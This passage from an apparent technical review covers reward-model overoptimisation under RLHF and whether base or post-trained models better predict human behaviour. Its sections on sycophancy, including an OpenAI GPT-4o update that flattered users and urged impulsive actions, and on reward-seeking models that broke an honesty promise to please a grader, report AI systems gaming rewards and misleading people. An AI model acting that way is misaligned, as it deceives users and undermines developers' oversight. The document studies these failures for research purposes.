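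The chosen answer's score is twice its true quality, but the answer is still much better than a random one, and it keeps improving when there are more answers to choose from. The top-scoring answer out of a million has a score of 6.9 and a true quality of 3.4. With errors like these, more optimisation is never harmful.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The result changes if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, so that it occasionally makes enormous ones. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. For example, the chance of an error above $x$ could be $1/x^3$ for every $x$ above 1. These errors have a standard deviation of 0.87, less than in the normal example, but they affect the choice of answer much more. The table gives the true quality of the chosen answer.

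| Answers to choose from | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.04 |

When the learned reward has heavy-tailed errors, the highest-scoring answer nearly always has a huge error and ordinary quality. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that the gain in quality can shrink to nothing as selection gets stricter. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being good when people make it a target.

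They also prove that a KL penalty may not help. In the example, one answer in a million has an error above 100. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time raises its average reward by about 1.5, at a KL divergence of 0.08. Errors above 10,000 occur once in a trillion answers. Giving those answers 0.01% of the time also raises the average reward by about 1.5, but the divergence is only 0.002. If the errors were normal with the same standard deviation, a gain of 1.5 would require a divergence of at least 1.5. A policy can reach any average reward with almost no KL divergence by going further into the tail, while its true quality stays at the reference model's level. The reward-tilted distribution doesn't exist in this case, because the sum in its denominator is infinite at every $\beta$.

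Such policies exist, but training might not find them, and real reward models may not have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open reward models gave to random and model-written text, and most of the distributions looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models overrated. A policy that output, 1% of the time, the best sequence they found would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of more than 13. They prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. In practice, though, errors are probably not independent, since the features that a reward model overrates may themselves make answers worse.

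### Measuring overoptimisation

Measuring the effect of reward errors directly would mean asking people to judge answers at many stages of training. To avoid this cost, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, which they treated as the "gold" standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold score.

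The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation. They fitted curves to the gold score $R$ in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}} = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. The best-of-n gain peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and falls to zero at $d = a/b$, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning gain peaks at $\ln d = a/b - 1$ and falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

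Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but didn't overoptimise more. Because the gold score fell, the errors can't all have been like those in the best-of-1,000 example, where quality never falls. Gao and colleagues think the score fell mainly because optimisation led to answers unlike the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the comparisons, a proxy may keep rewarding length well beyond the point where it helps.

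Later researchers found the same rise and fall in DPO and similar methods. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. In their mathematical model, the gain in true reward from $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$ can't exceed

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

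where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference model can't raise the ceiling, and it risks overoptimisation. More data raises the ceiling very slowly. With $p = 1$ and no limit on $K$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. The highest achievable gold reward grew roughly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, as predicted, though a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. They selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy. A model also supplied all the labels, so neither this study nor the 2022 one measures the gap between labels and what people want.

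### Accurate reward models and good policies

Developers usually judge a reward model by the share of held-out comparisons it predicts correctly, which is typically 60–75%. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, argue that this accuracy is only loosely connected to the quality of the final model. The reward model, the policy and the final evaluation each have a different target, and a rising reward during training doesn't guarantee that users will like the result. One of their examples is Llama 2's chat model, which refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, that is, stop a program.

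In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran experiments where a strong reward model stood in for people. They built another reward model that ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave all the answers nearly the same score. The policy's true reward rose more slowly with this model than with less accurate ones. Reinforcement learning makes an answer more probable according to how far its reward exceeds the average, so nearly equal rewards produce very small updates. Best-of-n doesn't have this problem because it uses only the ranking.

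A reward model's accuracy also depends on which answers it is tested on. Razin and colleagues trained a reward model on other models' answers. It judged 76% of pairs of such answers correctly, but only 59% of pairs from the policy it was supposed to train. Reward models with this pattern worked poorly for training policies and tended to cause overoptimisation, even though a benchmark of other models' answers would have ranked them highly.

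### Sycophancy

Some errors come from the judges. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it should correct them. Suppose a user states a false belief, and in 55% of comparisons judges prefer an answer that agrees with it to one that corrects it. A reward model that fits these preferences exactly scores the agreeing answer higher by $\ln(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.20$. If the reference model agrees 30% of the time, the RLHF optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ agrees 76% of the time. Fitting the reward model better wouldn't help, because it already matches the judges' preferences.

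Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse this mechanism in general in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Under light optimisation, sycophancy rises when agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. Under heavy optimisation, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can be enough to raise it. They also used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. Agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. In the example, if judges instead preferred the correction 55% of the time, the share of agreeing answers would fall from 30% to 5%.

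*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that people and reward models sometimes prefer a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Optimising answers against the reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot, increased some kinds of sycophancy but not all.

A well-known case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and didn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

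Before launch, some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. That trial measured the same kind of approval that the new reward encouraged, so it was unlikely to expose the problem. Thumbs-up ratings also come from the person who wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues suspect that people rating responses to their own prompts reward agreement more than independent raters do, because they are more likely to share any mistaken belief in the prompt.

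But RLHF may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open models at each stage of training. After SFT, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On a test of flattery in personal advice, the base models scored 41–53% and the SFT models 75–84%, so learning from demonstrations had a much larger effect. However, all three models were trained with DPO or a similar method, so the study doesn't test heavy optimisation of a separate reward model.

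Judges' preference for agreement also varies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three sets of human comparisons. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this was appropriate, since people also prefer agreement when the user is right. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, but −2.3 points in a dataset that sampled annotators from five countries. The amount of sycophancy that RLHF can amplify therefore depends heavily on who judges and what developers ask them.

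### Reward-seeking

A policy can exploit an error in its reward without representing the reward internally. It is enough that the policy produces answers the reward overrates and training reinforces them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies models that go further and base their behaviour on what they believe a grader will reward. When the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model behave the same way, so ordinary tests can't tell them apart.

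The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed the models' beliefs by fine-tuning two copies of the same model on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards completing the task and an OpenAI leadership that values honesty. For the other, they swapped the two preferences. The documents described only what each party wants, not how AI models behave, so they gave the models no behaviour to imitate. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

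The experiments used versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completing the task, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In coding tasks about harmless matters of style, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, though the trend varied between tests. An open model was also much more sensitive to the grader after it was trained to cheat on tests, with the average shift rising from 33 to 86 points.

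These results come mostly from coding tasks, and the training was aimed at improving capabilities, so they are better evidence about reinforcement learning in general than about learning from people's comparisons. But they suggest that optimisation can create a new way for reward errors to cause harm, because a reward-seeking model may follow a mistaken grader even when it has enough information to tell that its developers want something else.

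### Defences

One defence is the KL penalty. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it had much the same effect as stopping training early. Policies trained with and without the penalty had about the same gold score at a given KL divergence, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. The penalty is also weak against errors that the reference model already makes often. In the sycophancy example, raising agreement from 30% to 76% adds a penalty of only 0.045, about half of the resulting gain in reward.

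Another defence is to combine several reward models in an ensemble. In the best-of-1,000 example, averaging four models with independent errors raises the winner's true quality from 2.3 to 2.9. If half of each model's error variance comes from mistakes they all share, it rises only to 2.5, and even an unlimited number of models can't raise it above 2.6.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used cautious ensembles, which mark down answers that the reward models disagree about. Judged by a gold model, these ensembles eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling, and in PPO when combined with a suitable KL penalty. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because all the reward models sometimes made similar errors. Ensembles worked better when their members had separate pretraining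 runs than when only the fine-tuning differed. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a growing ensemble converges to the optimal policy for its members' average reward, including any bias they share.

Developers can also collect comparisons of the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model, which adds data where the policy has begun to exploit the reward model's errors. Gao and colleagues calculate that covering the same total distance $d$ in $k$ rounds instead of one raises the gold score by $b\,d \ln k$. At the distance where a single round peaks, three rounds would roughly double the score. The calculation assumes that the constants stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. In simulations with a gold model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement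 began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable approach, though it left less room for optimisation.

More comparisons from the same judges won't correct a bias they share. For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of answers that agree with a false belief. In the example, subtracting 0.20 would return agreement to 30%. They prove that the right amount keeps sycophancy from rising while changing the RLHF policy as little as possible. However, they haven't tested the method in training, and it requires a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs. Reward-seeking may be harder to remove. Højmark and colleagues warn that if developers penalise a reward-seeking model's bad behaviour, the model may learn only what the grader rewards in those situations.

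## Which kind of model predicts human behaviour better?

Someone selling a used bicycle for $100 wants to predict whether a particular buyer will pay that much, even if the buyer's decision is unwise. Maximum likelihood trains a model to make this prediction directly if the training data are buyers' decisions. A base model learns from much broader text, but that text includes many examples of people haggling, bluffing and holding grudges. RLHF moves a model towards answers that raters prefer, so it might make predictions worse when people do things that raters wouldn't recommend.

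### Decisions in repeated games

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compares how well base models and post-trained models predict 10,050 decisions that people made in four kinds of game. (Eilam Shapira, who led this study, is not the Shapira who analysed sycophancy.) The study used 120 pairs of open models, each with a base model and a post-trained model from the same developer. The last two columns show the number of pairs in which each kind of model predicted better.

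| Game | What the person decides | Decisions | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Whether to accept a proposed split of a sum of money | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | Whether to buy from a seller who may be lying about quality | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | Whether to accept a price, reject it or trade with someone else | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Matrix games | Which of two moves to make in each of ten rounds | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |

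The matrix games were the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one.

The researchers gave each model the rules, everything that had happened so far, and the beginning of an answer that stopped just before the decision. They read the model's probabilities for the possible next tokens. For example, if "accept" had a probability of 0.54 and "reject" had 0.36, the predicted chance of acceptance was 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36), or 60%. They calculated the correlation between these predictions and the actual decisions, counting an acceptance as 1 and a refusal as 0. The model with the higher correlation won the comparison.

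Base models won 213 of 235 comparisons (91%). The researchers started with 480 comparisons but excluded any in which either model put less than 80% of its probability on the permitted decisions, or both models' correlations with people's decisions were below 0.3. Without these filters, base models won 380 of 480 (79%). Some gaps were wide. In bargaining, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B had a correlation of 0.39 with people's decisions, while the post-trained version had a correlation of −0.27, meaning it tended to give acceptance a higher probability when people refused.

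The format of the prompt doesn't explain the result. Base models won about five times as often as post-trained models, whether both received plain text or the post-trained model's chat format. In bargaining and negotiation, the researchers tried ten versions of the prompt, including ones that told the model to predict a participant's decision, to be selfish or to follow its gut feeling. Base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons across these versions.

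### Single decisions

Post-trained models did better when people made only one decision. Shapira and colleagues tested the models on 2,416 one-shot matrix games, for which another research group had collected about 93,000 decisions. The models predicted the share of people who made each move. Post-trained models won 57 comparisons to 14 and were ahead in all 12 types of game.

They also won 62 to 28 on 1,001 choices between lotteries, where there is no opponent to trust or punish. In one example, a person chooses between a 60% chance of $10 (otherwise $2) and an 80% chance of $7 (otherwise $1).

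A similar change appeared within the repeated games once the researchers separated the first round from the rest.

| Game | Round 1: base wins | Round 1: post-trained wins | Later rounds: base wins | Later rounds: post-trained wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 32 | 61 | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 33 | 39 | 56 | 1 |
| Persuasion | 23 | 30 | 31 | 8 |

Only the first-round result for bargaining is statistically significant. The leads in negotiation and persuasion could easily be due to chance. The evidence is clearer that base models predict better once a game has earlier rounds.

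The lottery result also reversed in the five largest Qwen pairs, those with at least 32 billion parameters, where the base model predicted people's choices better than the post-trained one. For Qwen2-72B, the correlations were 0.81 for the base model and 0.72 for the post-trained one. Post-training may therefore help partly by making weaker models better at understanding the question.

### Normative and descriptive predictions

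Shapira and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing normative models, which represent what people should do or approve of, from descriptive models, which represent what people do. In a simple one-off choice, many people do roughly what a textbook recommends, but after several rounds with the same opponent, they retaliate, return favours and try to protect their reputations. Raters may not endorse this behaviour, but it is common in the text that base models learn from. On this account, post-training turns a descriptive model into a more normative one. The post-trained models did no worse on the one-shot games and lotteries, which suggests that post-training had not simply damaged their knowledge of people.

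The researchers also calculated the Nash equilibrium of each one-shot game, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. People's choices correlated at 0.62 with the equilibrium probabilities. The average correlation was 0.41 for post-trained models' predictions and 0.28 for base models', and the post-trained model was closer to equilibrium in 59 of 76 model pairs.

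This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. People's choices resemble the equilibrium in these games, so any model that gets better at predicting people will probably move closer to the equilibrium too. Games in which people depart from equilibrium would be a better test.

The equilibrium choice also may not be the one raters approve of. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, both players betray each other at equilibrium, but raters who value fairness and cooperation would presumably prefer that they didn't. Shapira and colleagues describe post-training as favouring cooperative, fair answers and treat closeness to equilibrium as evidence of this, but it is better evidence that post-trained models have learned to give textbook answers.

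The one-shot figures also conflict with the study's appendix, where every model's correlation with people's choices in these games is between −0.13 and 0.16. The 0.3 filter would have removed every pair, but the study reports 71 valid pairs. The 57–14 result must come from different figures or a different filter, and the paper doesn't explain which.

### What the base models' wins don't settle

A base model and its post-trained version differ in more than the use of a reward. Most post-training also includes SFT, which is maximum likelihood training on an assistant's answers rather than on the behaviour of people playing games. SFT alone could therefore make a model worse at predicting how people play.

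Separating the effects of the training stages requires a copy of the model from each one, and few developers release them, as *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) points out. The OLMo family is an exception. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) compared four stages of OLMo-2-7B on opinion surveys. Post-training brought the model's answers closer to those of respondents in the World Values Survey but further from those in two other datasets. No single stage consistently narrows outputs the most, either. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found that SFT narrowed the stories of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model more than DPO did, while DPO had the larger effect on the 13-billion-parameter version.

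Correlation also measures something different from likelihood. Suppose people accept 70% of offers in one situation and 30% in another, and both situations are equally common. Three models give these predictions:

| Predicted acceptance in the two situations | Correlation with decisions | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 0.4 | −0.61 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.4 | −1.39 |
| 51% and 49% | 0.4 | −0.69 |

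The second model is so overconfident that guessing 50% every time would give a higher likelihood, but it has the same correlation as the perfect model. Even the perfect model's correlation is only 0.4 in this example, because individual decisions are partly unpredictable. Most of the base models' correlations in the repeated games were below 0.5, but a low correlation need not mean a poor model.

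This makes it harder to explain Shapira and colleagues' results by narrowing alone. They suggest that RLHF suppresses retaliation and other behaviour that raters dislike, because the reward-tilted distribution concentrates on high-reward answers. But if RLHF raised the log-odds of accepting by the same amount in every situation, the order of situations by predicted probability of acceptance would stay the same, and a correlation of 0.39 could hardly become −0.27. Post-training must have changed which offers the model predicts people will accept, as well as how confident its predictions are.

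The 235 comparisons are also not fully independent, because 32 of the 120 pairs come from the Qwen family and some pairs share a model. The reported odds of less than 1 in $10^{40}$ that the base models' lead is due to chance assume that every comparison is independent. A more cautious test is to count families. Base models led in each of the seven largest, which would happen 1 time in 128 if the two kinds of model were evenly matched and the families were independent. So the lead is probably real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the published figure suggests.

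No model in the study learned from these players, so the results show how well general language models transfer to the games rather than how well maximum likelihood would do with the right data. The players' opponents were language models, though most players didn't know this, and people might behave differently towards one another.

Reading token probabilities may understate how well post-trained models can predict people. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o could describe a 70/30 distribution accurately while always sampling the same answer. A post-trained model might therefore do better if asked what percentage of people would accept an offer. But stated percentages can be unreliable too. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) asked models how likely travellers were to fly to each of 300 airports. Llama models of different sizes agreed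 on the five most likely destinations less than 13% of the time, so they can't all predict travellers well.

### A test using likelihood

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) directly measures the likelihood that language models assign to people's actual responses in psychology experiments. The researchers assembled Psych-201, a dataset of hundreds of experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. Each entry is a transcript of one person's whole session. In one experiment, for example, participants press one key if "seaplane" is an English word and another if it isn't. The researchers calculated the likelihoods using participants they had set aside for testing.

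Nearly every post-trained model in the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families predicted human behaviour less well than its base model. The average drop was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. These effects are small. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a difference of 0.11 would mean that a random base-model score beat a random post-trained one 53% of the time. But the gap has grown in newer models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

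Overconfidence could account for a lower likelihood, so the researchers also checked how often each model's most probable response matched the person's. Post-trained models did worse on this measure too. Overconfidence alone would not cause this, because it doesn't change which response is most probable.

Binz and colleagues found that post-training made predictions worse in every domain they studied, including risky choices, whereas Shapira and colleagues found that it helped with lotteries. The difference may come from the measures, since likelihood penalises overconfidence much more than correlation does. It may also come from the prompts. A transcript in Psych-201 includes the participant's earlier responses, so the model can learn from them even in an experiment about lotteries, as it can in the later rounds of a repeated game.

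Giving the models details about a participant, such as age, nationality, education and clinical diagnoses, changed the scores by only −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations. A persona can make a simulated group look more realistic without improving predictions about individuals.

How researchers prompt base models can also affect such comparisons. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) found that two small base models described abstract concepts in a more humanlike way than their post-trained versions did. But the base models needed example answers to follow the task, and choosing different examples could shift their answers by 6 to 8 percentage points, compared with 3 to 4 for the post-trained models.

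### Training on what people do

A more direct use of maximum likelihood is to fine-tune a model on human behaviour. A well-known example is Centaur (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on Psych-101. This dataset, the predecessor of Psych-201, contains data from about 60,000 participants. According to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), Centaur predicted new participants' behaviour better than cognitive models psychologists had designed for particular kinds of experiment, and it generalised to unfamiliar tasks.

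In the Psych-201 study, Centaur's predictions improved by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10) on experiments it hadn't trained on. This gain is about twice the size of the loss from ordinary post-training. Further training can therefore make a model better at predicting human behaviour if the training data record what people did.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and could probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not the data came from people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that matching people's responses doesn't show that a system produces them in a similar way. These objections don't make Centaur's predictions less accurate, but they matter more when someone uses it to explain a choice or to predict behaviour in conditions very different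 from those in its data. Interpretable models may also be at least as accurate as Centaur. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* describes GeCCo, a system that uses a language model that hasn't been fine-tuned to write cognitive models as computer code. These models matched or beat both Centaur and the best handmade models.

Survey answers give similar results. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict how different groups answer public opinion questions. They built SubPOP, a dataset that pairs each group with the distribution of its answers and is 6.5 times larger than earlier ones. They scored models by the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability would have to move, and how far, for the predicted distribution to match the real one. For example, moving 10% of a group's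 answers two steps along a scale gives a distance of 0.2. Fine-tuning reduced this distance by 32–46% compared with the best existing methods. Shapira and colleagues report that the same study found that, without this fine-tuning, post-trained models were much worse than base models at predicting opinions.

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, applied the method to conversations with chatbots. Developers often test an assistant by having another assistant play the user, but it tends to be unusually clear and cooperative, and it rarely ends the conversation. The researchers instead trained a model called UserLM-8b on the users' side of 343,951 real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o first wrote a short summary $g$ of what each user wanted. The model then learned to maximise

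$$\sum_t \ln \pi(u_t \mid g, u_1, a_1, \dots, u_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

where $u_t$ is the user's message at turn $t$ and $a_t$ is the assistant's reply. A final marker teaches the model when users stop.

On a separate set of 8,011 conversations, UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 7.4 on the users' messages, which means it assigned a typical token a probability of about 13%. Llama 3 8B Instruct, a post-trained model prompted to act as a user, had a perplexity of 36.3, which corresponds to a probability of just under 3%. UserLM-8b also varied its opening messages about as much as real users did and was much better at predicting when a conversation would end.

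Before any training on users' messages, the Instruct versions of Llama predicted those messages better than the base versions did, in both model sizes and on both datasets. For the 8-billion-parameter models on the separate conversations, perplexity (lower is better) was 36.3 for the Instruct version and 40.9 for the base version. This may not reflect a better understanding of users, because the Instruct models had more training on chat formats and the researchers had tuned their prompts. After training on users' messages, the models that started from the base version did better. The one that started from the 8-billion-parameter Instruct model had a perplexity of 27.3, far above that of UserLM-8b, which started from the base version.

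Naous and colleagues then had GPT-4o help simulated users with 65 maths and programming tasks. It solved 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They regard the lower figure as more realistic, but a simulator can also make a task harder by being a poor user. UserLM-8b conveyed about 76% of the necessary information, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o, and it often added demands that weren't in the task. The study didn't include real users attempting the same tasks, so it's unclear which figure is closer to GPT-4o's success rate with real users.

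### Where optimisation helps prediction

Post-training can improve predictions when people mostly agree. *SimBench* (2025) compared base and post-trained models on questions with varying disagreement, measured by entropy from 0 to 1. Post-training helped on low-entropy questions, made no difference at about 0.8, and hurt above that. On a yes-or-no question, an entropy of 0.8 is a split of about 76% to 24%. This fits the theory, because a model that concentrates on one answer loses little when nearly everyone gives that answer.

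General-purpose models can predict the average well while missing the differences between people. If half of a group rates a product 2 out of 10 and the other half rates it 8, a model that always predicts 5 gets the average right but matches nobody's rating. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared 20 models on 12 behavioural science tasks and found a milder version of this. General-purpose models predicted the average response more accurately, while models trained on behavioural data better preserved the variety of responses. Two post-trained models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5, stood out on the leaderboards. Outsiders can't compare them with their base versions, so their success may come from better pretraining rather than post-training.

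The clearest evidence that pursuing a reward can improve prediction comes from board games. Imitation models of strong chess players tend to play worse than the people they copy, probably because they pick a move without looking ahead. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu et al., 2021) added a search through possible future moves but penalised it for departing from the imitation model. The search objective resembles that of RLHF, with the chance of winning as the reward, the imitation model as the reference, and a weight $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$.

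Suppose an imitation model gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 40%, but search shows that B raises the chance of winning by 0.1. With the RLHF form of the penalty and $\lambda = 0.1$, the odds of B rise by a factor of $e^{0.1/0.1} \approx 2.7$, so its probability becomes 64%. If strong players choose B 65% of the time, the average log-likelihood of their moves improves from −0.77 to −0.65. Weakening the penalty to $\lambda = 0.01$ makes the model play B almost every time, and the log-likelihood falls to −3.36, much worse than the original imitation model's.

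The experiments followed this pattern. The table shows how often each model's top choice was the move the person played.

| Players | Imitation alone | Search, best penalty | Search, weakest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

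The gains from search are small but well beyond the margin of error, and in chess they grew with the players' skill. After an adjustment to the search's output, the likelihood assigned to people's moves also improved. Search helps because the players are pursuing the same reward, and stronger players plan further ahead. Someone buying a bicycle isn't trying to win a rater's approval, so there is less reason to expect a reward based on approval to improve predictions of what they choose.

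In Diplomacy, a seven-player game of alliances and betrayals, anchored search predicted people's moves only as well as imitation did, but it scored 1.4 times as much as the imitation model when playing. Agents trained by reinforcement learning played far less like people. One that learned from scratch predicted 29.1% of human moves, and even one that started from a model of human play predicted only 37.8%.

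## Can one training method serve both aims?

Reinforcement learning trains a model to raise a score, and that score can measure how closely the model resembles people. In chess, for example, human-anchored search predicted people's moves better because it optimized for a reward. But training on some measures of resemblance still produces a model that gives the same answer every time.

### Resemblance as a reward

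Suppose a judge gives a model a reward of 1 if its advice matches what a randomly chosen person wrote and 0 otherwise. In the tablecloth example, the best policy would always recommend salt. The same policy would maximise the average raw probability of people's answers. If the reward is instead the log-probability that the model assigns to the person's answer, the objective is maximum likelihood, and the best policy recommends salt 60% of the time, as people do.

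SFT already maximises that objective, so reinforcement learning is useful here mainly when a model reasons before it answers. People's replies don't come with a record of their thoughts, so the model has to invent some. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, treat the thoughts $z$ as a hidden variable and maximise a lower bound on the log-probability of the real reply $y$:

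$$\ln \pi(y \mid x) = \ln \mathbb{E}_z[\pi(y \mid x, z)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_z[\ln \pi(y \mid x, z)]$$

Each update trains the model on the real reply with ordinary SFT, given a sampled thought, and reinforces thoughts that made the real reply more probable. A thought that settles on salt makes the real reply less probable whenever the person wrote detergent, so the bound is highest when every thought leaves the model at 60/40 between the two. Thinking can help the model work out what people might say, but it shouldn't commit the model to one option in advance.

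The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the next line in everyday conversations. They compared this objective with a reward from an AI judge, which scored how similar each generated reply was to the real one and how much of the real reply's information it contained. Two people then chose between generated and real replies without knowing which was which.

| Training | Average log-probability of real replies | Preferred to the real reply |
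|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| SFT | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Log-probability reward, with thinking | −1.24 | 49.75% |
| Judge's reward, no thinking | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's reward, with thinking | −10.2 | 0% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training while the model became worse at predicting people, because the model learned to write long, over-accommodating replies. The judge was another copy of the same small model, so a better judge might have done less damage. The preference test used only 100 samples, too few to distinguish 49.75% from 47.25%. The improvement in log-probability is better evidence that thinking helped. This method serves only the aim of prediction, and it would learn to repeat a common misconception just as SFT does.

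### OdysSim

The largest open attempt to combine the two kinds of training is OdysSim (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, June 2026). Its corpus combines 62 public datasets, which contain 21.4 million interactions and about 10 billion tokens. They include chatbot logs, Reddit threads, court hearings, behavioural experiments and some dialogue written by language models. Many sources don't identify the speaker, so the researchers generated a profile of the speaker from the first 60% of each conversation. They left out the rest so that the profile couldn't reveal how the conversation ended.

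Training had three stages. The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the corpus by maximum likelihood, which they call midtraining. This lowered its perplexity on human turns from 12.5 to 5.0. They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of a post-trained model for each of the 23 tasks in their benchmark. The reward was a check against a known answer for some tasks and an AI judge's score for others, with no KL penalty. Finally, each of these 23 models generated eight answers per prompt, and the researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train the midtrained model on the best one. The final model therefore never went through reinforcement learning itself, but it learned to imitate answers selected using a reward.

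The table shows average benchmark scores. "Reward stages" means the specialists' reinforcement learning followed by SFT on their best answers.

| Starting model | No further training | Human data only | Reward stages only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B base | 47.8 | 39.4 | 60.5 | 62.6 |
| 8B base | 26.9 | 41.1 | 63.8 | 64.6 |
| 8B post-trained | 48.3 | 43.1 | 66.0 | 65.7 |

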